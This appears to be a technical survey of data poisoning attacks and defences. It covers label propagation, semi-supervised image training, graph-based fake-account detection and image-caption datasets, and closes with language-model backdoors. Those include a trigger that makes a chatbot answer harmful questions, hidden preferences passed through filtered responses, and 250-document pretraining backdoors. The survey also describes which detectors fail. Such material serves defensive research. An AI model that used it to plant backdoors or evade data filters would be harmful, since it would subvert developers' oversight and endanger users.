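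The bridge does not change the result of a vote among labelled neighbours. The nine inserted examples are not counted because they have no labels, and the deer is still $10s$ away. The attack works only if a label can pass through unlabelled examples to reach T.

A label can spread farther through the graph when fewer examples are labelled. Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe estimate that with 40 labels among 50,000 examples, a random walk could travel about 35 times the linking distance before it reaches a label. A ten-link bridge is well within that range. In an ordinary label audit, nearly every example has a label, so the walk stops after one step. An attacker would have to label the bridge examples too, and only the few nearest to T would count in the vote on its label. This is the same as the outvoting attack, which takes eleven planted examples when $k = 20$.

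The protection is weaker if the audit runs after a semi-supervised method has filled in the missing labels. By then every example in the bridge is labelled "deer", so those next to T also vote "deer".

### Carlini's attack on unlabelled images

Researchers had already used bridges to attack clustering algorithms, which group data without labels. A few examples inserted between two clusters could make the algorithm merge them. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, adapted the idea so that an attacker could choose one image and the wrong label an image classifier would give it.

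The victim has a small labelled dataset and a much larger unlabelled one, perhaps scraped from the web. People don't check the unlabelled images carefully, because that would take as much work as labelling them. FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch, the training methods that Carlini attacked, train the model on its own guessed labels for these images, and the model updates its guesses as it learns.

Neural networks tend to make similar predictions for similar images, and these methods strengthen this tendency by training the model on slightly altered copies of the images. A guessed label therefore spreads from one image to others like it, much as it would along the links of a similarity graph, although none of these methods builds one.

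The attacker picks the image to misclassify, say a truck, and finds an image of a deer in the labelled dataset. They then add a series of unlabelled images that blend the deer into the truck, pixel by pixel, ending with the truck. The model learns the labelled deer first. It soon gives the same label to the blend that is nearly all deer, trains on that guess, and then does the same with the next blend. In one run that Carlini tracked, the model labelled the truck as a deer after about 80 passes through the data. Adding a single unlabelled image near the boundary between the classes doesn't work, because the model labels it correctly.

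Carlini tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled images. When 0.1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned, or about 50 images, the attack succeeded against FixMatch in seven of eight trials. With so few trials, a true success rate of 50% would not be very surprising. A larger test trained 1,600 models, each with half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the usual training, and 51% of those attacks succeeded. When the desired label was "bird" or "cat", 85% of attacks succeeded, compared with only 25% for "horse". Some individual images were almost impossible to attack, and Carlini could not explain why.

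Across three methods and three datasets, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% poison and 91% with 0.5%. The poisoned models were as accurate on ordinary images as clean models. Earlier clean-label attacks with the same goal needed to alter about 1% of a labelled dataset.

Several of the failures fit the toy calculation. When Carlini placed too few blends near the target image, the label typically spread only about 90% of the way to it. Splitting the same number of images between several bridges always worked worse than putting them all in one. In the toy example, three bridges of three examples each have a combined strength of 0.033, about half that of one bridge of nine.

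A neighbourhood vote on the guessed labels would probably not catch a successful attack. In the version that worked best, about eleven of the 50 blends lie in the third of the bridge nearest the target. If those eleven are more similar to the target than any real image, they form a majority of its 20 nearest neighbours, and all eleven have the attacker's label. Carlini did not test this.

The blends look odd, so a person glancing through the data might discard them. Carlini therefore also made bridges with a *generative adversarial network*, a model that produces realistic images and can gradually change one into another. With 1% poison, nine of ten attacks succeeded. When the attacker knew none of the labelled images, also with 1% poison, only 24 of 48 attacks produced the desired label, although all 48 made the model misclassify the target.

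### Are better methods more vulnerable?

Carlini found that the more accurate training methods were easier to poison. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against each of the three newest methods when 0.2% of the data was poison. Four older methods, which got only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images right, were rarely affected. To check that accuracy was the reason, Carlini made the new methods less accurate by using a smaller model and shorter training, and the attack then worked less often.

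Carlini's explanation is that better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including the attacker's. This is plausible, since a method that can't carry a label from one real deer to another won't carry it across a bridge between two classes either. The check using shorter training is less convincing than it looks, because it also gives the label less time to cross the bridge. Carlini acknowledges that the attack may instead suit the newer methods because it was developed using them, but considers this unlikely.

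Accuracy gained from having more labels has a different effect. When CIFAR-10 had 4,000 labelled images instead of 40, successful attacks fell from five in eight to one in eight for MixMatch and from five in eight to two in eight for UDA, but stayed at seven in eight for FixMatch.

### Two defences against bridges

Carlini proposed two defences that search the unlabelled data for bridges.

One defence examines the images. Pixel-by-pixel blends of two images lie on a straight line in the space of pixel values, and real photographs almost never do, so a program can find the blends in under ten minutes. This test misses bridging examples made by a generative network. A more general version groups images by pixel distance and removes the largest cluster, which stopped the attacks completely. But Carlini points out that small shifts or changes of colour would make the pixel distance between similar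 images large.

The other defence watches the model during training. A real photograph of a deer takes its guessed label from many other images, while a blend takes it almost entirely from the blends next to it. Let $\Delta_t(u)$ be the change in the model's predicted probabilities for image $u$ during pass $t$ through the data. If $u$ influences $v$, a change in the prediction for $u$ should be followed one pass later by a similar change for $v$. In essence, the defence computes

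$$I(u,v) = \sum_t \lVert \Delta_t(u) - \Delta_{t+1}(v) \rVert^2,$$

where a *small* value indicates a strong influence. It then averages the five smallest values for each image and flags the images with the lowest averages.

In a typical run on CIFAR-10, real images averaged about 0.02 and every poisoned image was below 0.0002. The defence separated the two groups perfectly in every successful attack Carlini tried. When an attack failed, the defence still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the real ones, about 50 in a dataset of 50,000. The real images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, and removing such images did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

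This defence needs neither labels nor a fixed measure of similarity, so it suits the attack well. However, it requires training the model twice, once to find the poison and once without it. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to make the bridge depend on more of the real images. Carlini expected future attacks to defeat this defence.

### Backdoors through unlabelled data

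An attacker can plant a backdoor without a bridge between classes. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) took real images of the class they wanted the model to output, added a faint grid pattern, and put them into the unlabelled data. If the class is "horse", the model eventually labels these images correctly as horses. Once it trains on those labels, the images work like any clean-label backdoor, with the grid as the trigger.

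The attack therefore depends on the training method labelling the poisoned images correctly. With FixMatch, the backdoor became stronger only after the model began to label these images as horses.

Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the data in nearly all their tests. The attack success rate was above 80% in 14 of 18 combinations of dataset and training method, and between 50% and 57% in the other four. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and sometimes rose. Earlier backdoor attacks had mostly failed against semi-supervised learning. Narcissus, for example, had a success rate close to zero, because semi-supervised methods crop, distort and blank out parts of the training images, which destroys its delicate trigger. The new attack's trigger is a repeating grid that covers the whole image, so it survives these changes. The attack also remained effective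 against five existing defences.

*Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, also from 2022, reaches a similar conclusion with two other simple attacks. It stresses that the attacker can't set the labels of the poisoned images, and so has to anticipate which labels the model will guess.

A neighbourhood check is unlikely to detect these images because, as with other clean-label backdoors, their labels are right. Looking for bridges wouldn't help either, because the images don't connect two classes. Carlini's second defence might work better if images with the same grid strongly influence one another during training, but these images also get their labels from ordinary horse images, so their scores could look normal.

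### Attacking the labels that spread

Label propagation has a second weak point, which is that it infers all other labels from the few it is given. In the digit test of Liu and colleagues, flipping two of 50 labels was enough. The attack was harder with more labels. With 1,000, it took about five flips on the same digits and about 30 on a collection of news articles.

Keeping the true labels of the unlabelled examples secret gave no protection. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could choose which labels to flip almost as well by using the method's own predictions instead. On the digits, the attacker chose exactly the same flips with the predictions as with the true labels.

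Liu and colleagues also describe how to attack the graph by altering the labelled examples instead of their labels. An attacker could move a correctly labelled truck away from the group of trucks that depends on it and move some labelled deer closer. All the labels would still be correct for the original photographs, but the graph would now label the group of trucks as deer.

One defence is to have people verify the most important labels and treat them as trusted anchors. Experiments by Franci and colleagues show how much the choice of labels matters. In one experiment, which involved telling cats from ships, a quarter of the images had labels, and the attacker flipped the most influential 10% of these.

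| Countermeasure | Error rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 17.3% |
| Attack, no countermeasure | 35.7% |
| Attack, then label some new images | 34.8% |
| Attack, then recheck the same number of influential labels | 23.8% |

Rechecking a third as many labels as had been flipped undid about two thirds of the damage. Adding the same number of new labels made almost no difference.

Rechecking works because the attack leaves wrong labels to find, but a bridge leaves none. In the toy example the deer is correctly labelled, so a reviewer would approve it. The reviewer might never even look at it, because Franci and colleagues measure influence only along direct links. The deer has almost no direct influence on T, although it supplies 85% of the answer through the bridge. Their shortcut ranked labels almost perfectly on handwritten digits but only moderately well on cats and ships, so indirect influence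 may matter even without an attacker. The full propagation matrix would reveal the deer's influence but would take more computation.

New anchors can still help against bridges if they are near the examples under attack. In the toy example, a labelled truck at distance $s$ from T was enough to resist the bridge. The defender usually doesn't know which example the attacker has chosen, so they have to spread anchors throughout the data to protect every example. Carlini's results with 4,000 labels suggest that this helps some training methods much more than others.

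### Links that are costly to forge

Bridges are easy to add because links in a similarity graph depend only on how similar the examples are. An attacker can link a new image to someone else's photograph just by making the two look alike. In other kinds of graph, a link requires the cooperation of whoever is at the other end, and some well-known defences rely on this.

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) introduced TrustRank, a method of ranking web pages that pushes spam down the list. People first check a small set of pages and mark the good ones as trusted. Trust then spreads from these pages along hyperlinks, weakening with distance. A spammer can create thousands of pages that link to one another, but none of them receives any trust unless a reputable page links to at least one. The method relies on the assumption that reputable pages rarely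 link to spam.

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues applied similar reasoning to social networks in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012). Their method takes short random walks along friendships, starting from accounts known to be genuine. Someone running fake accounts can easily connect the fakes to each other, but a genuine user has to accept each friendship with a fake. If there are few such friendships, few walks reach the fake accounts.

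A random walk's chance of crossing from genuine users to fake accounts depends heavily on how many friendships join the two groups. Suppose that genuine users have a million friendships among themselves and 100 with fake accounts. A random walk among the genuine users then has about a 100 in 2 million chance of crossing at each step, and about a 0.1% chance of crossing within 20 steps. Creating more fake accounts, or more friendships between them, doesn't change this. But if 100,000 friendships join the two groups, more than half of the 20-step walks cross. The walks also have to be short, because a long enough walk will cross even if there are only a few links.

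Links between classes are common on some networks. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) used a Twitter graph in which each link joined two accounts that followed each other. About 18 million of its 265 million links were between fraudulent and normal accounts. Many people follow back without checking, so a mutual follow is weak evidence that an account is genuine.

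### What an attacker gains by changing links

Wang and Gong tested how well such methods hold up when somebody running fake accounts deliberately changes their links. The main detector they attacked is a relative of label propagation. It gives each account $u$ a score

$$p_u = q_u + w \sum_{v \text{ linked to } u} p_v,$$

where $q_u$ is positive for accounts known to be fake, negative for accounts known to be genuine and zero for the rest, and $w$ is the same for all links. An account with a negative score passes as genuine. The attacker therefore wants links to accounts with strongly negative scores and may drop links to other fakes.

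They selected 100 fake accounts to protect and allowed up to 20 link changes for each. They scored each change by difficulty, giving 1 to a change between two fake accounts, 10 to a link with one of 100 genuine accounts that the attacker had already taken over, and 100 to a link with any other genuine account. The attack searched for changes with a low total score that would hide the fake accounts.

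Before the attack, the detector caught all 100 fake accounts. The table shows the share it missed after the attack, for the case where Wang and Gong picked those accounts at random.

| Graph | Links per account | Missed, random changes | Missed, all changes cost the same | Missed, realistic costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44 | 4% | 78% | 60% |
| Enron emails | 11 | 6% | 100% | 89% |
| Epinions reviewers | 21 | 3% | 98% | 92% |
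| Twitter | 25 | 2% | 85% | 82% |

Raising the cost of the most useful links reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The total costs imply that fewer than 15% of the changes can have been of the highest-cost kind, so the attacker avoided ordinary genuine accounts and probably relied on the 100 stolen ones instead. If so, the system's security depended more on how easily an attacker can steal a few accounts than on how readily genuine users accept strangers.

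The attack was weakest on Facebook, where accounts had the most links, so 20 changes made up a smaller share of them. On the Epinions graph, an attacker who knew only 20% of the genuine accounts and the links between them did nearly as well as one who knew the whole graph. The same changes also worked against other detectors. When the 100 fakes were a connected group on Facebook and all changes cost the same, a random-walk method missed 92% of them and a graph neural network missed 54%.

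The costs of 1, 10 and 100 are assumptions, and only the Twitter graph contained actual fake accounts. For the other three graphs, Wang and Gong copied the genuine network, treated the copy as fake, and joined the two with 10,000 random links. The results therefore show that high costs don't guarantee safety, but not what an attack on a real network would cost.

### Limiting what one source can link

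The owner of a dataset can try to make similarity links harder to create too. A simple rule would be to ignore links between examples from the same contributor. In the toy example, a single contributor could then place only one useful example between the deer and T. An example at the midpoint would give the route a strength of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, far below the 0.011 of the link to the labelled truck.

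Two accounts are enough to defeat this rule. If they take turns supplying the examples along the bridge, every link between consecutive examples joins two different contributors' examples and keeps its full strength. The rule would also affect honest users, because a photographer's pictures of the same truck could no longer share a label directly.

Capping the number of examples from each account scales better. With a limit of five, an attacker would need ten accounts to supply the 50 images in Carlini's attack. As with outvoting, this is a serious obstacle only where new accounts or domain names are hard to get.

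### Guarantees for bounded changes

The certificate for a nearest-neighbour vote gives the number of examples an attacker must change to alter the result. We can derive a similar guarantee for the harmonic solution in terms of links. Let $f_T$ be T's value before the attack, and let $g$ be the combined strength of all T's routes to labelled examples. Suppose the attacker adds unlabelled examples whose links to the original unlabelled examples, including T, have total weight $\omega$.

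A random walk from T can be affected only if it enters the added examples before it reaches a label. The expected number of entries is at most $\omega/g$, so the probability of entering is no higher than that. At worst, each affected walk would have ended at $-1$ and now ends at $+1$, a difference of 2. The value of T therefore changes by at most $2\omega/g$, and its sign can't change as long as

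$$\omega < \frac{g\,|f_T|}{2}.$$

If T has direct links of weight 0.61 to 20 labelled trucks, then $g$ is about 12 and $f_T$ is $-1$. The guarantee then covers added links with a total weight of up to about 6, which is ten times the weight of the bridge's link to T. In the original toy example, $g$ is only 0.011, so the guarantee fails once $\omega$ reaches 0.0055. A single bridge example at distance $s$ adds about a hundred times that weight.

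The guarantee is useful only if something limits $\omega$. In a similarity graph built from scraped images, the attacker decides how many examples to add and how closely they resemble the existing ones, so no limit exists unless the owner imposes one. Social networks often cap the number of friends an account can have, but a cap can be too high to help. Wang and Gong allowed 20 changes for each protected account, and most of those accounts escaped detection. No valid certificate could have covered that many changes for the accounts that escaped.

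## Captions and text: data without class labels

The disagreement score counts neighbours whose labels differ, so it needs a fixed set of classes such as "deer" and "truck". Most scraped data has no such classes. An image comes with a free-text caption, a chatbot's training examples pair an instruction with a response, and a web page is just text. For such data, a neighbourhood check must compare something other than class labels, and the table lists the most natural candidates.

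| Data | What makes two examples neighbours | What the check compares |
|---|---|---|
| Image and caption | Similar images | The captions |
| Comment rated for toxicity | Similar wording or meaning | The ratings |
| Two responses ranked by preference | Similar prompts and responses | Which response people preferred |
| Instruction and response | Similar instructions | The responses |
| Raw web text | Similar text | No agreed counterpart of a label |

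### Comparing captions

Two people rarely describe a picture in the same words, so a check on captions has to measure how far apart they are instead of whether they match. Models like CLIP make this possible because they encode images and text in the same space. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, use such a model to score image–caption pairs. One of their examples is a photograph of a train with the caption "This is a plane from the front view". The score combines three distances:

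- The distance $d_{mm}$ between the image and its own caption. A train is far from a caption about a plane.
- The distance $s_n$ between the caption and the captions of similar images. Photographs of trains mostly have captions about trains.
- The distance $s_m$ between the image and the images of similar captions. Captions about planes mostly accompany planes.

For an image $x$ with caption $y$, the score is

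$$s = d_{mm}(x,y) + \beta s_n + \gamma s_m,$$

$$s_n = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(y, y_j)\; e^{-\tau_1 d(x, x_j)}\; e^{-\tau_2 d_{mm}(x_j, y_j)},$$

where $(x_j, y_j)$ are the $k$ pairs whose images are closest to $x$. The formula for $s_m$ swaps the roles of images and captions. If the captions were class names and both exponential weights were 1, $s_n$ would be the disagreement score.

The $\tau_1$ weight reduces the influence of distant neighbours, and the $\tau_2$ weight reduces the influence of neighbours whose own captions fit badly. With $\tau_2 = 5$, a neighbour at distance 0.8 from its own caption counts 61% as much as one at distance 0.7. Because the formula divides by $k$ rather than the total weight, a pair surrounded by doubtful pairs gets a lower $s_n$ and looks too clean.

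Zhang and colleagues also prove when the neighbour terms carry any information. Let $\zeta$ be the share of a caption's neighbours that really mean the same thing, $p$ the share of neighbours with wrong captions, and $\delta$ the average gap in distance between unrelated images and images of the same thing. If both kinds of distance have variance $v$, an unweighted $s_m$ ranks a random wrong pair above a random correct one with probability

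$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar\zeta\,(1-p)\,\delta}{\sqrt{2v/k + \mathrm{Var}(\zeta)(1-p)^2\delta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\bar\zeta$ is the average of $\zeta$. Suppose half of the neighbours are relevant, 40% have wrong captions, $\delta = 0.2$, $v = 0.01$ and $k = 30$. The probability is 99% if every caption has the same share of relevant neighbours, and 96% if that share varies with a standard deviation of 0.2.

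The theorem assumes that wrong captions are equally common in every neighbourhood, and that captions similar to a wrong one belong to images unlike the image it was paired with. Honest mistakes may roughly satisfy these assumptions, but an attacker who adds thirty photographs of trains with captions about planes breaks both.

### How much the neighbours add

Zhang and colleagues tested LEMoN on four captioned datasets after replacing the captions of 40% of the images with captions from other images, sometimes from the same category or with a noun in common. They compared it with CLIP similarity, which uses only $d_{mm}$, and with a nearest-neighbour check that sorts the captions into 100 clusters and treats each cluster as a class. The table gives the AUROC.

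| | Flickr30k (photographs) | MSCOCO (photographs) | MM-IMDb (film posters) | MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour check on caption clusters | 0.711 | 0.766 | 0.612 | 0.629 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.851 | 0.641 |
| LEMoN, fixed settings | 0.936 | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.663 |
| LEMoN, tuned settings | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.860 | 0.704 |

Forcing captions into classes loses most of their information. LEMoN does much better, but most of its performance comes from comparing each image with its own caption. Its neighbour terms made the ranking slightly worse on three of the four datasets with fixed settings, but helped on three once the settings were tuned. Tuning requires examples that somebody has already checked, though about 100 to 500 were enough.

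The neighbours looked more useful on real errors. Zhang and colleagues took the 200 examples each method ranked most suspicious and checked them by hand without knowing which method had chosen them. On Flickr30k, 41% of the examples LEMoN chose had wrong captions, compared with 32.5% for CLIP similarity. On MSCOCO the figures were 25.5% and 19.5%. Since most of the examples chosen by either method had correct captions, it makes sense that the researchers recommend using the scores to pick candidates for expert review instead of deleting examples automatically. They warn that rare concepts and under-represented languages may cause false alarms.

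One result seems to contradict the advice not to train the encoder on the data under test. On the chest X-rays, LEMoN's AUROC rose from 0.704 with a general biomedical encoder to 0.772 with a CLIP model that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch on the corrupted pairs. This is probably because the wrong captions were random, so the model had no consistent pattern to learn from them but could still learn a lot about X-rays from the correct captions. FLIP's flips all push the model in the same direction, so it learns a wrong pattern. An encoder trained on a clean version of the X-ray data did better still, at 0.885. With either of these X-ray encoders, the neighbour terms added less than 0.01 AUROC over CLIP similarity alone.

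### Looking for isolated images

LEMoN's experiments included no deliberately poisoned data. To detect poisoned image-caption pairs, Huang and colleagues train a CLIP model on the suspect data and look for images in unusually sparse parts of its feature space. Unlike LEMoN, their method does not compare captions.

Carlini and Terzis found that a model trained on poisoned pairs gives images with the attacker's patch very similar features, whatever else they show. These images cluster far from ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues take a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measure each image's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with $k = 16$. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, the other 2,047 pairs contain no poison 81% of the time, so a patched image usually has only distant, clean neighbours.

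Some clean images also lie in sparse regions. The *simplified local outlier factor*, or SLOF, allows for this by comparing an image's distance with the same distance for its neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{\text{dist}_k(q)}{\text{dist}_k(o)},$$

where $\text{dist}_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. An image that is 0.8 from its sixteenth neighbour, among neighbours for which that distance is 0.4, scores 2. An image as crowded as its neighbours scores about 1.

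The table shows SLOF's AUROC on three sets of web images with captions: CC3M (2.3 million pairs were still available), CC12M and RedCaps. The last column gives the share of clean CC3M pairs that the method would flag to catch 95% of the poison.

| Attack | Share poisoned | CC3M | CC12M | RedCaps | False alarms, CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, caption changed | 0.01% | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.937 | 0.25% |
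| Faint picture blended in | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.03% |
| One chosen image with many captions | 0.01% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.06% |
| Three triggers for different targets | 0.1% | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.970 | 4.4% |
| Small patch, correct caption | 0.07% | 0.971 | 0.897 | 0.893 | 11.2% |

These are strong results at very low poisoning rates, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 can still raise many false alarms. In CC3M, a poisoning rate of 0.01% is about 230 pairs. Catching 95% of them would mean flagging about 218 poisoned pairs and 5,750 clean ones. For patched images with correct captions, catching 95% would mean flagging about 1,500 poisoned pairs and 258,000 clean ones.

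The results also depend on the image encoder, which was a ResNet-50 for the figures above. With a vision transformer, SLOF's false alarm rate for the blended picture rose from 0.03% to 63%, although the plain distance to the sixteenth neighbour still worked almost perfectly. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50, whatever model the owner then trains.

### Why random batches help

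Huang and colleagues compare images within batches because searching the whole dataset would take too much computation. The batches may also make the detector more accurate by separating poisoned images from one another. The next table shows results for the patch attack as the share of poisoned images increases.

| Share poisoned | Expected poisons per batch | Distance to $k$-th neighbour (AUROC) | SLOF (AUROC) |
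|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, $k = 16$ | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 1%, $k = 16$ | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5%, $k = 16$ | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10%, $k = 16$ | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| 10%, $k = 256$ | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At 10%, a patched image's sixteen nearest neighbours are probably all patched as well. These neighbours are as isolated as the image itself, so the ratio in SLOF falls towards 1. Raising $k$ to 256 includes clean images among the neighbours and restores the contrast. The number of poisons doesn't fully explain the failure, because at 5% the 102 poisons could also fill all sixteen places, yet SLOF was nearly perfect. Patched images presumably still lay further apart than ordinary ones at that rate.

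A search of the full dataset could have the same problem at a much lower poisoning rate, though nobody ran this comparison. At 0.1%, CC3M would contain about 2,300 patched images, easily enough to fill one another's neighbour lists.

Huang and colleagues tested one attacker who knows about the detector, controls training and adds a penalty for high SLOF scores on the poisoned images. The attempt failed, and detection improved slightly. But someone who poisons web data doesn't control training, so the more practical approach is to choose images or triggers that don't isolate the poisoned examples. Detection was weaker for patches with correct captions, which shows that this approach can help the attacker.

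The detector also found 798 similar images of a birthday cake in CC3M, all with the same odd caption about candles "in the form of number icon". Nobody is known to have planted them. When Huang and colleagues searched for a pattern that would make a CLIP model match other images to that caption, they found one that worked 92% of the time on their own model and 99% on a public model trained on CC12M. The same search for a great white shark found patterns that worked only 45% and 13% of the time. The repeated cake images therefore seem to have created an accidental backdoor.

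### Density and agreement

A density test checks whether an example has close neighbours, while an agreement test such as LEMoN checks whether its caption fits those neighbours. An ordinary photograph of a truck with a caption about deer has plenty of close neighbours, so density gives little reason to suspect it, but its caption doesn't match theirs. A density test may also treat a photograph of a very rare animal as isolated even though its caption is correct.

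The two tests also need opposite kinds of encoder. LEMoN can easily catch a patched truck image with a caption about basketball if the encoder has never learned the patch. If it has, training has moved the image's embedding towards those of captions about basketball, so all three LEMoN distances could be small. The density test relies on that same movement to separate the patched images from the rest. An auditor could therefore run an agreement test on an independent encoder and a density test on a model trained on the suspect data, though training the second model takes extra compute.

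### Toxicity and preference labels

Some text does come with labels. For example, developers train chatbots to avoid harmful output using comments and conversations that people have rated as safe or toxic. These labels also contain errors. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that an average of 3.4% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets, including Amazon reviews, and notes that training sets may contain more errors because people check them less carefully.

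Docta, a data-cleaning tool from a group that includes two of SimiFeat's authors, applies the neighbour approach to safety labels. It uses a text encoder to place comments with similar meanings close together, then compares the ratings of neighbouring comments, much as SimiFeat compares the classes of similar photographs.

The first premise is less secure here than for photographs. A threat and a news report quoting it may have nearly the same wording, while an insult and a threat may have little in common apart from being toxic. Toxic comments are also usually a minority. Suppose 30% of the comments about some subject are toxic and the encoder doesn't separate them from the rest. A majority vote would then flag every correct "toxic" label in that region and approve every toxic comment mislabelled as safe. Deleting the flagged comments would remove the examples most needed to train a safety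 classifier. The check is more useful if the encoder separates comments by tone and intent as well as by subject.

In preference data, people choose the better of two responses to a prompt, $A$ and $B$, so the label describes a relation between the responses. If an auditor lists the responses in the opposite order, the label flips although nothing about the example has changed. One solution is to describe the pair by the difference between the two responses' features, $e(A) - e(B)$, with the label $+1$ if people preferred $A$ and $-1$ if they preferred $B$. Swapping the responses then reverses the sign of both the difference and the label.

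Similar pairs of answers need not have the same winner. A small factual error can make one of two nearly identical answers worse but may barely change its embedding. Annotators also have different tastes. A high disagreement score may therefore reflect a hard choice rather than a labelling mistake.

### Responses as labels

An instruction can have many good responses, so comparing the responses to similar instructions works only if they should have something in common, such as a refusal. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot answer harmful questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses such questions. Each poisoned example was a harmful question followed by a trigger and a harmful answer. An equal number of examples had no trigger and ended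 in a refusal.

Souly and colleagues did not run a neighbourhood check, but an auditor could do so by treating "answered" and "refused" as the labels. If the trigger has little effect on the embedding, a poisoned question will lie among other harmful questions, half of them answered and half refused. Its disagreement score would then be about 0.5, which would not identify it as poisoned. The even split comes from the design of the experiment, and in a dataset with many more refusals, an answered harmful question would stand out.

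The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) leaves nothing so obvious to compare. The researchers asked one language model, the teacher, to respond to the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset. They privately told it to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to keep its answers short. They then deleted every response that matched any of about 100 text patterns related to the target, or in which another model detected any sympathy for it. The remaining responses look like harmless short answers, such as a conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

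Models trained on these answers still came to favour the target. Draganov and colleagues asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, country or leader, and counted how often it named the target. The effect appeared even when teacher and student came from different companies. Earlier work on *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a preference through unrelated text such as strings of numbers, had mostly found the effect between models with a common origin.

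### What similarity could find in such data

Word-count filters and language-model judges each caught at most 6% of the poisoned responses, even when the judge was given the target and a description of the attack. On clean data, the basic word-count filter flagged 3.6% and the basic judge 7.8%, so neither flagged poisoned responses more often than clean ones. The same kinds of filter caught every example of a cruder backdoor that used an unusual trigger word.

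Draganov and colleagues also tried four defences that look for unusual examples among text features. Three of them (activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE) also appeared in the experiments on images. The fourth, isolation forest, scores an example by how few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the examples each defence kept.

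| | United Kingdom | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 36% | 78% | 66% | 59% |
| Activation clustering | 30% | 64% | 56% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% | 78% | 72% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 36% | 82% | 56% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 32% | 68% | 50% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on known poison | 36% | 56% | 34% | 0% |
| Rewriting every response | 52% | 24% | 32% | 22% |

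With only 50 questions, a difference of ten points could easily be chance. None of the four feature-based defences clearly helped, but they are designed to detect a minority of examples that differs from the rest, and every response in these datasets was poisoned. An agreement test would have the same problem, because a poisoned response's neighbours would all be poisoned too.

The classifier in the table is better evidence of how little each response reveals about its source. Draganov and colleagues trained it to sort responses into five groups, one clean and four with different targets, and it was right about 30% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. A large collection of responses might reveal more. If the classifier kept the same advantage on 1,000 responses drawn evenly from the five groups, it would get about 300 right, compared with 200 from guessing, a gap of nearly eight standard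 deviations. This favours comparing whole datasets over judging examples one at a time, but the comparison would still require samples of similar poison to learn from, which a real defender would rarely have.

The table shows that for GPT-4.1 Mini, naming of Reagan fell from 78% to 24% after rewriting, though naming of the United Kingdom rose. This suggests that Draganov and colleagues are too pessimistic about this model when they describe the effect of rewriting as marginal. Part of the signal is probably in the wording, but enough survived a complete rewrite that an encoder designed to capture meaning rather than wording would not obviously do better.

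The choice of instructions creates a further problem for neighbour checks. Five thousand poisoned responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a story, led the model to name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for the same number of poisoned responses to less open-ended requests. Good responses differ most on open-ended requests, so comparing neighbours is least informative there.

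The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned responses, not their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned responses with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. An attacker who can add only a few examples to a large collection is therefore unlikely to succeed this way. An attacker who supplies a whole dataset of model-written answers might succeed, and checking who made the dataset would then be more useful than comparing its entries. A version with a trigger, which made models favour Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan, also used a large share of poisoned examples (25,000 of 50,000).

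### Raw text and 250 documents

A web page used for pretraining has no caption, rating or separate response to serve as a label. Its source, language or estimated quality could be used instead, but an auditor cannot infer from them what the page should contain. The next word could also serve as the label for the text before it, since the model learns to predict it, but many continuations are normally acceptable. If an attacker invents a phrase, it appears only in the attacker's own examples, so its neighbours would all come from the attacker and their labels would agree.

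Souly and colleagues showed that such an attack can succeed with few documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. A successful attack makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

In one study, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. They trained larger models on more text, as is usual, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

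The same pattern held for backdoors with other goals. The success of a backdoor that switches a model from English to German depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The same was true of the backdoor for harmful questions, even when the clean fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

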